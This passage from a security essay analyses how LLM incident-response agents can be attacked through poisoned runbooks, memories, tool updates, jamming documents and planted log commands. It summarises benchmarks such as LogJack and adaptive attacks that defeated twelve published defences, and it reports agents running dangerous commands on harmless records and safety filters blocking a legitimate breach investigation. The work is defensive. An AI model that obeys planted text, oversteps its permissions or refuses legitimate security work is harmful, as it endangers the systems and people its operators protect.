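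An account list also does not control who can read the data at its destination. An attacker who can't get the agent to use an outside account might get it to post data in one of the shop's public tickets, where the attacker can read it.

Labels address that problem only if they are correct and an attacker can't change them. Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant told Infosecurity Magazine (*AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*) that his testers had found systems where an attacker could change data classifications and so get past leak-prevention software. A model can also repeat confidential data in its own words, and the new text has no label unless the system adds one. Information-flow designs such as CaMeL address this by tracking where data came from. But if the shop labelled everything derived from its logs as confidential, the agent couldn't even tell a supplier that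 checkout was slow.

A cap of a few hundred characters per message would have stopped the copying of whole repositories, but it would let a 16-character password through. Mandiant also recommends watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. But an incident response agent that reads telemetry and then updates a supplier's ticket follows that sequence routinely, so the alarm would go off during ordinary work.

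## Poisoned runbooks and stalled responses

An incident response agent also consults material written before the incident. This includes runbooks, which give instructions for handling known kinds of fault, and incident histories, which record past faults and their fixes. Some agents also keep a memory of notes from their own earlier investigations. Planted telemetry usually misleads an agent about one incident, but a false runbook can mislead it every time the same alert fires, long after the attacker has left.

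An attacker can also try to delay the response. If the agent refuses to answer, repeats the same step or works through a queue of pointless alerts, the attacker gains time even if none of the agent's conclusions are false.

### How an agent chooses what to read

The shop might have several thousand runbooks, tickets and incident reports, which is too many for a model to read during an outage. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) selects the few most relevant to the agent's question. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system also turns the question into a vector, scores each document by how close its vector is to the question's, and passes the top few to the language model.

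Suppose the agent searches for "password service: failed logins above limit" and the system returns three documents. The similarity scores here are invented.

| Document | Author | Similarity | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket that repeats the alert's wording and recommends an old release | Attacker using a supplier's login | 0.93 | Yes |
| Runbook for failed logins | Shop's engineers | 0.84 | Yes |
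| Report on a login outage in March | Shop's engineers | 0.79 | Yes |
| Runbook for refused card payments | Shop's engineers | 0.41 | No |

The ticket ranks first because the attacker copied the alert. The score reflects what a text is about, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is accurate.

Attackers can often guess what the system will search for, because alerts use fixed wording. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe RCACopilot, a diagnosis system that chooses a procedure by alert type and then looks for past incidents with the same likely cause. Anyone who has seen one of an organization's alerts could write a document to match the next one.

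Least privilege doesn't prevent this, because the agent is supposed to read all four documents. Read permission determines whether the agent may open a document, but doesn't account for its provenance, the record of who wrote it, who changed it and when. The shop may let only five engineers edit its runbooks, but if the search index also covers tickets from suppliers, the model receives both together.

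### Five planted texts among 2.7 million

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions a poisoned text must meet. The system must retrieve it for the chosen question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. They wrote a separate piece of text for each condition and joined the two.

In the more restrictive version of the test, the attacker could choose the target questions and add five texts to the database for each, but could not read the database or query the retrieval system or the model. On general-knowledge questions, with 2,681,468 clean texts in the database, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

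According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), that attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. The models tested are also old, and they answered factual questions instead of choosing repairs. An agent that compared a poisoned runbook with current metrics might reject it.

But outnumbering the correct texts may be easy in incident response. If an organization has one good runbook for failed logins, two planted texts outnumber it. A new kind of fault may have no runbook, in which case a planted one would be the only guide. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) notes that troubleshooting guides are hard to keep current as cloud systems change and often fall short on new types of incident.

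Some attackers can make a command look like it comes from a runbook without writing to the runbook store. In LogJack, Shah planted log lines that cited made-up procedure numbers. GPT-4o resisted a crude order in all five trials, but ran a command in all five when the log line attributed it to a fake standard procedure. This comparison covered only two planted texts. A program could detect a fake reference by looking up the procedure number in the organization's real runbooks.

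### Notes the agent writes for itself

An agent's memory lets a visitor with no write access affect later investigations. For example, the agent might read the visitor's false explanation in a log, save it as a lesson about the password service, and retrieve it the next time logins fail. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit, and that existing prompt injection defences did not cover these attacks.

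Early results relied on assumptions that favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an attack whose developers claimed success rates above 70% on most datasets, but largely in idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes another that had to store the same text hundreds of times, so it would fail against a memory system that removes duplicates.

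*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker, who could add hostile text only once, to a single tool result in the first of a series of tasks. The agent then continued with ordinary work. The 93 series covered office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna with one of five memory systems. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task.

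| Memory system | Original text | Text refined against that system |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% |

For the last column, another model repeatedly rewrote the text using feedback from practice runs. The refined text often had little effect when the agent first read it, but it succeeded more often in later tasks for all five systems. With Mem0, it succeeded in 9.7% of first tasks and 21% of later ones. A company that tested only the session in which the hostile text arrived would have underestimated the attack.

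Deleting the original poisoned note may not be enough to clean up, because agents sometimes wrote new notes based on it. With A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks in which the refined text resurfaced involved at least one of these new notes.

In a fuller memory, the planted text competed with more entries. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks came from all four areas, the attack reached a later task in 0% of runs on Letta and up to 45% on the other systems.

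None of these tasks involved incidents, and a language model judged the results. But poisoned notes affected tasks in the same area more than unrelated ones, and an incident response agent does the same kind of work every day. It also receives the same alerts repeatedly, which would help the system find a poisoned note again.

### The Amazon Q release

An agent also depends on outside software. The tool descriptions in Log-To-Leak changed an agent's behavior without altering its code, but a poisoned update can alter the code too.

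Amazon Q Developer is AWS's AI coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's build settings contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included the code in official version 1.84.0. Shah describes the code as a prompt telling the assistant to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts.

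AWS confirmed that the malicious code reached customers but said a syntax error stopped it from running, so it changed no services or customer environments. The confirmed damage was a compromised release, which AWS withdrew and replaced. Shah links the incident to AWS's bulletin AWS-2025-019, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), but that bulletin covers separate prompt injection flaws.

This was a faulty control at AWS, where a narrower token would have prevented it, but a residual risk for customers. They could have installed the official version from the official source, with every local control working, and still received the attacker's instructions. The attacker's mistake prevented the harm. Least privilege would have limited what a working version of the attack could do, but a poisoned update could still direct the shop's agent to roll back the password service.

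Settings files carry a similar risk. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's plugins. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's settings files could run automatically. SC Media reports that these commands could have stolen cloud credentials, and that AWS released a patch on 12 May 2026, about three weeks after learning of the problem. If an incident response agent loads its tool settings from a code repository, anyone who can edit those settings has some control over the agent.

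### Documents that stop an answer

Retrieval jamming uses a planted document, called a blocker, to make a model say that it lacks information or that answering would be unsafe. A refusal is harder to recognise as an attack than a wrong answer, because models often refuse even without an attack and a refusal contains no claim to check.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tested this in *Machine Against the RAG* with one blocker document per question. The attacker could add and edit that document, question the system repeatedly and see the answers. The attacker knew the exact wording of the victim's question, but not which models the system used.

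The blocker began with a copy of the target question, followed by 50 tokens (word fragments). A program replaced these tokens one at a time, keeping the changes that brought the system's answer closer to a refusal. The copied question was enough to get the blocker retrieved more than 97% of the time. The blocker was never retrieved for other questions, so ordinary use of the system would not have revealed it.

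The system normally retrieved five documents, so the model usually had four clean ones alongside the blocker document. The blocker still stopped six small open models from answering 28% to 73% of the questions they had answered before, depending on the model and settings. In a 10-question test on larger models, it prevented answers to three questions on GPT-4o-mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few to give a reliable rate, and all of these models are now old.

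Rewording the question cut the success rate on the small models to between 2% and 16%. The blockers also looked like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text could separate most of them from normal documents. An attacker could avoid that filter by writing a plain instruction to refuse. This worked on up to 90% of questions in some settings, but only on models that follow instructions in retrieved text.

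The optimised attack would be difficult for a visitor to the shop, who can't question the agent and read its replies. It would be easier for a supplier who could edit a ticket and see how the agent's comments on it changed.

### Safety filters during the Hugging Face breach

Genuine evidence can also stop a model from answering. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in The Stack, its security team tried to analyse the logs with frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code.

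Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not name the model it first tried, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a secondary account, names Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers, which kept stolen credentials in the logs from reaching an outside provider. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the investigation covered more than 17,000 actions by the attacker.

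Hugging Face stopped the breach despite the refusals. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the company detected and contained it before OpenAI made contact. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes that changing models delayed the response, but he doesn't say by how long. He also argues that most organisations couldn't have switched as quickly as Hugging Face, whose business includes hosting such models.

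There is no sign in these accounts that the attacker wanted to trigger the filters. But an attacker could trigger them deliberately by leaving alarming commands in the logs, without knowing what question the agent would ask. Providers can't simply switch the filters off, because an attacker may send the same material and claim to be investigating it.

### Alert floods and runaway loops

An attacker can delay a response even when the agent answers every question. Suppose the shop's agent runs four investigations at once and each takes five minutes, so it can finish 48 an hour. If an attacker triggers 240 alerts by causing errors across the site, the queue is five hours long. If an alert about a stolen staff account then joins the end of the queue, the intruder may finish the attack before the agent investigates it.

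This kind of flood takes little effort to create, because a short burst of failed requests can start an investigation, as it did in the AIOpsDoom trials. No published study appears to have measured how well language-model agents cope with deliberate alert floods.

Grouping alerts by service would reduce the 240 alerts to at most 20 investigations, which the agent could finish in 25 minutes. But the alert about the stolen account might end up in the same group as hundreds of failed logins, and the agent could attribute the whole group to the most common error.

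Agents can also exhaust their budgets without an attacker. Help Net Security reports a Mandiant case study in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to other software in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

An incident response agent could get stuck in a loop caused by its own repairs. Restarting a service causes a few errors, the errors raise an alert, and the alert starts the agent again. An attacker could keep the loop going by sending a few bad requests after each restart.

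Bilal and colleagues want operators to set an execution budget for each level of autonomy. At the accounting agent's average price, a limit of 500 calls would have capped the bill at about $1,700. But if all investigations share one daily budget, an attacker can use it up by noon with a flood of false alerts, leaving the agent unable to investigate a real intrusion that afternoon. The shop could reserve part of the budget for alerts that visitors can't easily trigger, such as a change to an administrator's permissions.

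### When the trusted author is wrong

A digital signature lets a program check who approved a document and whether anyone has changed it since. If the shop's agent accepted repair instructions only from signed runbooks, it could still use the attacker's ticket as evidence, but not as a source of instructions. The program that retrieves documents has to enforce this rule, because a model may not reliably separate evidence from instructions.

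A signature doesn't show that a runbook is still correct. Instructions to roll back the password service to a particular release may have been sound until engineers found a security hole in that release. The runbook's signature remains valid, so the organization also needs to remove outdated runbooks from the index.

Write controls limit how many people can introduce a false document. If a second engineer must approve each change, one stolen account is no longer enough. But the second engineer still has to examine the change, and a wrong release number in a long runbook is easy to miss.

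Signatures help less with memory. The agent writes the notes itself, so a signature would prove only that a note came from the agent, which is also true of a poisoned note. The shop could instead wait to save each lesson until an engineer has confirmed the cause of the incident, and delete it after a few months. The agent would then learn more slowly. Yang and colleagues did not test whether defences like these work.

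Even accurate records can lead to harm. Shah's harmless test cases included reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs already made. Llama 3.3 70B ran commands classed as dangerous in 44% of the harmless trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. Signing the old reports would not have changed this. None of the models ran such a command in these trials when their instructions ruled out carrying out fixes.

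If an attacker takes over a trusted author's account, or the author makes a mistake, the signed runbook may be more dangerous than an unsigned one because both the agent and the engineers have reason to trust it. The organization then depends on checks that don't use the runbook, such as comparing the proposed release with a list of vulnerable releases. It should also record which documents the agent reads during each investigation. If an engineer later finds that a runbook was false, the organization can use that record to identify which incidents to reopen.

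A manual fallback limits delay. If the agent has no diagnosis after 10 minutes, a separate program could send the original alert to the on-call engineer, so that a jammed search delays the response by 10 minutes instead of a whole night. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a related change that gets serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The fallback program would also need to group alerts, because otherwise 240 alerts would send the engineer 240 messages.

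A second model can also help, since blockers built for one small model jammed other models on at most 19% of questions in tests by Shafran and colleagues. Hugging Face, quoted in SC Media, advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run internally before an incident. Bianco recommends tracking how often models refuse, which the shop could do by running its agent on logs from old attacks. Help Net Security notes that most benchmarks don't report refusal rates under jamming.

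These fallbacks deal with delay much better than with false documents. An engineer or a second model that takes over from a stalled agent will probably consult the same runbooks. If a runbook recommends the vulnerable password release, the engineer may carry out the rollback that the agent never proposed.

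## Why prompt injection defences remain incomplete

Most attacks on an incident response agent work because the model accepts text that an outsider wrote. Many would fail if the model always recognised that an outsider wrote the text, or if a filter always caught it first. Developers have worked on both defences since the term "prompt injection" appeared in 2022, and the strongest models now resist most of the attacks in standard tests. No defence has been shown to stop every attack, and there are reasons to expect some to keep working.

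### The argument in four premises

1. The operator's instructions and the outsider's data reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. The model tells them apart by judgement that it learned in training, not by a fixed rule.
3. That judgement is sometimes wrong.
4. An attacker can search for the cases in which it is wrong.

If all four premises are true, an attacker with enough attempts will probably find text that works.

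The program that runs the shop's agent joins the operator's instructions, the alert and the log lines into one text and splits it into tokens. Markers show where the log begins and ends, but they are tokens too. The model generates a rollback request token by token, computing each one from the whole sequence. No step in that computation prevents a visitor's browser string in the log from influencing the request.

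Current models read instructions and data as a single sequence, but developers could build them differently. Experiments support the claims that models make mistakes in judgement and that attackers can find these mistakes, but they don't rule out a future model whose mistakes are too rare for anyone to find.

### The comparison with SQL injection

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that it is dangerous to treat prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, which has a reliable fix. Security engineers often make this comparison.

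Suppose a website looks up customers by name. If the program pastes the name directly into a database command, a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name and never as a command.

David C argues that a language model doesn't distinguish instructions from data, because it only ever predicts the next token. Defences that detect attacks, mark data or train the model to prefer instructions are all attempts to add that distinction. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike a classic confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, which engineers can repair. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and avoiding language models where a system can't tolerate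 the remaining risk. He also warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection.

The argument from token prediction is weaker than it sounds, because a model without a built-in distinction between instructions and data might still learn a very reliable one, and developers can build one in. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) cites ASIDE, a design that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different representations from the model's first layer onwards.

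But the comparison leaves out that an incident response agent reads logs to choose a repair, so their contents have to influence its choice. A customer's name never needs to influence which command a database runs. Even a model that never followed instructions in a log could treat a false explanation there as true, as models did with injected data in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

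Pant and colleagues offer a proof that no model of the usual kind can guarantee complete protection from within. They imagine a judge who sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must decide whether it came from the operator or an outsider. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible judge is wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical representations and 1 if their representations never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best judge is wrong 5% of the time. Only a TV of 1 allows perfect judgement, and the proof assumes that a model which processes both kinds of text together doesn't reach it.

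The other half of the proof is that a model's good behaviour on its training examples can't guarantee good behaviour on other inputs. Developers can train a model on only a finite number of examples, but an attacker can express the same content in an unlimited number of ways.

This shows that the defences offer no guarantee, but it doesn't show that a working attack always exists. In a small test by Pant and colleagues, five known attack techniques changed how two models worded their refusals, but neither model did what the attacker wanted.

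The proof also concerns a narrower property than an incident response agent needs. The property requires the model's decisions about tools to depend on what outside text means, not on how it is encoded. A false diagnosis misleads through its meaning, so a model that fully met this requirement could still roll back the password service.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no wrapper, a program that rewrites a prompt before the model reads it, can give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. Suppose a danger score runs from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as safe. The wrapper leaves prompts that score 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. Because it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach, which scores exactly 0.5 and so isn't safe.

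Letting through a prompt exactly on the line between safe and unsafe is a minor failure, and Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions to show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through. Their proof doesn't apply to a filter that simply blocks suspicious prompts.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) covers only filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Its proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and uses a model built for the purpose, which may not behave like any real one.

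None of these results rules out every defence. Pant et al. and Bhatt et al. both leave out defences that act outside the model, such as a separate program that decides which tool calls may run. The evidence against relying on the model's own resistance is therefore mainly experimental.

### How the defences work

Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted data. Spotlighting, like the structured prompting that Pandey and Bhujang tested, uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data to keep the model on its task. Both need few resources and work with any model, but they rely on the model to follow the extra directions.

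In adversarial training, developers show the model many attacks and reward it for ignoring them. They hope it learns to ignore attacks in general and doesn't just memorise the examples.

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking that developers train the model to apply when instructions conflict. The developer's instructions typically rank above the user's, and both rank above anything in a tool's output. Text in the shop's logs would rank lowest, so an instruction there to ignore the operator should fail. A hierarchy helps less with a false diagnosis, because acting on it may not conflict with any instruction. The operator told the agent to end the outage, and following the diagnosis appears to be a way to do that.

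Detectors are input filters that use a separate model to score text and block anything above a threshold the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. If the shop writes a million log lines a day and its detector wrongly flags one harmless line in a thousand, the agent loses 1,000 genuine lines a day, perhaps including the one that explains the outage.

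Some defences instead use a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the data. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the data probably caused it.

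### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; later published at USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one.

The attacks all repeat the same cycle of proposing text, scoring how close it came to success, and using the best attempts to write new ones. The methods differ mainly in who or what proposes the text.

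- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which change of wording would help most.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- In human red-teaming, people try to break the defence. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

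| Type of defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting 99%, prompt sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Detectors | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero. The rate against MetaSecAlign, for example, was 2% on a standard set of attacks. The attack on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when it was designed using knowledge of how the defence works, and 76% when it wasn't.

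The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks and models. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different problem, jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model.

The injected text that succeeded often contained nothing plainly hostile. Some of it presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. A detector can't block such text without also blocking many genuine workplace messages. In the study, adding either Protect AI or PIGuard already cut the share of the test suite's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard had little effect on ordinary work, but it also stopped few attacks.

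A fixed test can make a model look safer than it is. The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search method succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The spotlighting defence reduced that to 47%, so a defence can make attacks harder and still fail to stop many of them.

People did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual submissions still failed. In the competition's challenge against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models.

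Attackers may no longer need much expertise to adapt an attack to a defence. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes how AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

Attackers in these experiments could submit text, see how the agent responded and try again, up to 800 times in the automated search. A visitor to the shop sees at most whether the website changes. However, a visitor who knows or guesses which model the shop uses could practise on a private copy of the set-up and submit only the text that worked there. Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how well such attacks carry over. They also left out most designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because their attacks would have failed against those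 designs in most scenarios.

### LogJack's planted commands

The tasks in that study were mostly office work. Shah's LogJack benchmark, run in April 2026, instead uses records that an incident response agent would read, such as application logs, error reports and software build output.

Shah wrote 32 attack texts, each containing a command for the agent, and placed them in realistic cloud records. Another ten records contained no attack and described realistic errors or incidents that engineers had already resolved. The agent could request any cloud or system command, but the test software intercepted these requests, so "ran" here means the model tried to run a command.

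Each of eight models received each attack text five times under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 trials per set. The active instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, the passive ones told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the encouraged ones told it to carry out any fix it identified. The table shows the results under the active instructions.

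| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
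| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

Six of the attack texts were designed to make the agent run outside code or give the attacker direct control of the machine. Six of the eight models ran at least some of these commands, but the two Claude models ran none of them under any instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials. It ran no dangerous commands on the harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on hostile ones, so most of them may reflect a general readiness to make changes.

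Shah concludes that noticing an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. The totals alone don't prove this, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to notice the attack in 45 trials, and all 31 of its dangerous commands could have come from those trials. In a clearer case, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a planted command suspicious and removed the outside address that data would have gone to, but still ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

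Telling the models not to carry out fixes helped a great deal. Seven of the eight then ran the planted command in at most 1.9% of trials, but Llama 3.3 70B still did so in 30%. This instruction doesn't limit an agent that only advises, but an operator who wants the agent to make repairs can't use it.

Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Protect AI's detector each caught one of the 32 attack texts, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's guardrail doesn't inspect what tools return, so it could not detect them. The detectors flagged the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the commands look like ordinary operations, a problem that also helps the false diagnoses in AIOpsDoom escape detection.

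LogJack may overstate the risk to the hypothetical shop, because its agent could run commands that the shop's agent has no permission to use. It may also understate the risk, because Shah wrote the attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0% is therefore no evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who adapts their attacks. Shah also used unvalidated word patterns to decide which commands counted as dangerous. The published margins of error are too narrow, because Shah treated five trials of the same text as independent.

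### How far resistance has improved

Newer models resist more attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures how often indirect prompt injection succeeds within a given number of attempts. The first six rows of the table below come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The other four come from Gray Swan's later public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

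| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

The two sets may not use identical attacks, so large differences between them matter more than small ones. Claude Opus 5's attack success rate is almost two thirds lower than its predecessor's, while some recent models that anyone can download remain easy to attack. A company that moved its agent to one of those models to keep its logs in-house could lose much of its resistance to prompt injection.

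OpenAI published its own results for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks, the kind that arrive in logs, therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, roughly 290 times the rate for direct attacks.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but a model can do well on a test because the test has become too easy. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses to fix before release. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

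PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* attacks succeed on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, though this is a vendor's claim about its own test. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions.

AI developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests "represents meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

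These figures mainly count hidden instructions that worked, so they don't measure how often a false diagnosis in a log would mislead a current model.

### What a 1% success rate means over 100 attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

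1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Better models force attackers to make many more attempts, but they do not stop an attacker who can automate requests without being noticed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At the 0.2% rate measured for Claude Opus 5, the attacker needs 347.

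The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and published results show where that assumption fails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one, 10 and 100 attempts on an older model. Schneier on Security quotes rates for one and 15 attempts on two newer models.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
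|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, and by far the most at 100 attempts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack never works on half of all targets and works 2% of the time on the other half. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts would break only 43% of the targets, not the 63% the formula predicts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* attributes the Opus 4.5 figures to coding tasks and reports a rate of 0% when the same model operated a computer, which suggests that the setting matters a lot.

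Learning has the opposite effect, because an adaptive attacker's later attempts are better than the earlier ones. The standard attack on GPT-5 Mini had a measured success rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it would never succeed, however many times it was tried. But the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues broke the undefended model in three quarters of scenarios, and typically needed 58 queries when it succeeded.

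The defender can also learn from failed attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who goes unnoticed has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each failure and shutting the attacker out, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. This works only if someone reviews the failures, and an agent that ignores a planted log line may leave no record of having seen it.

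At the shop, an attempt is an investigation in which the agent reads the planted text. A hundred failed web requests may trigger only one investigation. If the agent can complete 48 investigations an hour, 100 attempts would take a little over two hours and create a noticeable run of alerts.

An attacker can avoid that by trying many companies once each. If 100 shops use similar agents and each faces a 1% risk, each shop might reasonably regard its risk as small, but the attacker would still expect one success on average. If all the shops used the same model, text that fooled one agent would be more likely to fool the others.

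## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Because planted text can deceive any model, some designs surround the model with ordinary programs that limit what it can do when deceived. AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. CaMeL has the agent write its plan before seeing any untrusted data. A constrained-action system accepts only responses from a short list, and a propose-commit gate checks each change before it takes effect.

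### Replacing visitors' text in telemetry

AIOpsShield relies on programs writing telemetry in fixed formats. A failed login always produces the same sentence apart from the username, so AIOpsShield can find and replace the username without judging whether it is hostile.

Pasquini and colleagues set the tool up before the agent goes live. They run AIOpsDoom's crawler and request generator against the application, with a unique marker word in place of the false explanation. They then search all logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including versions with different capitalization or in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. An outsider can write to any field where the marker appears.

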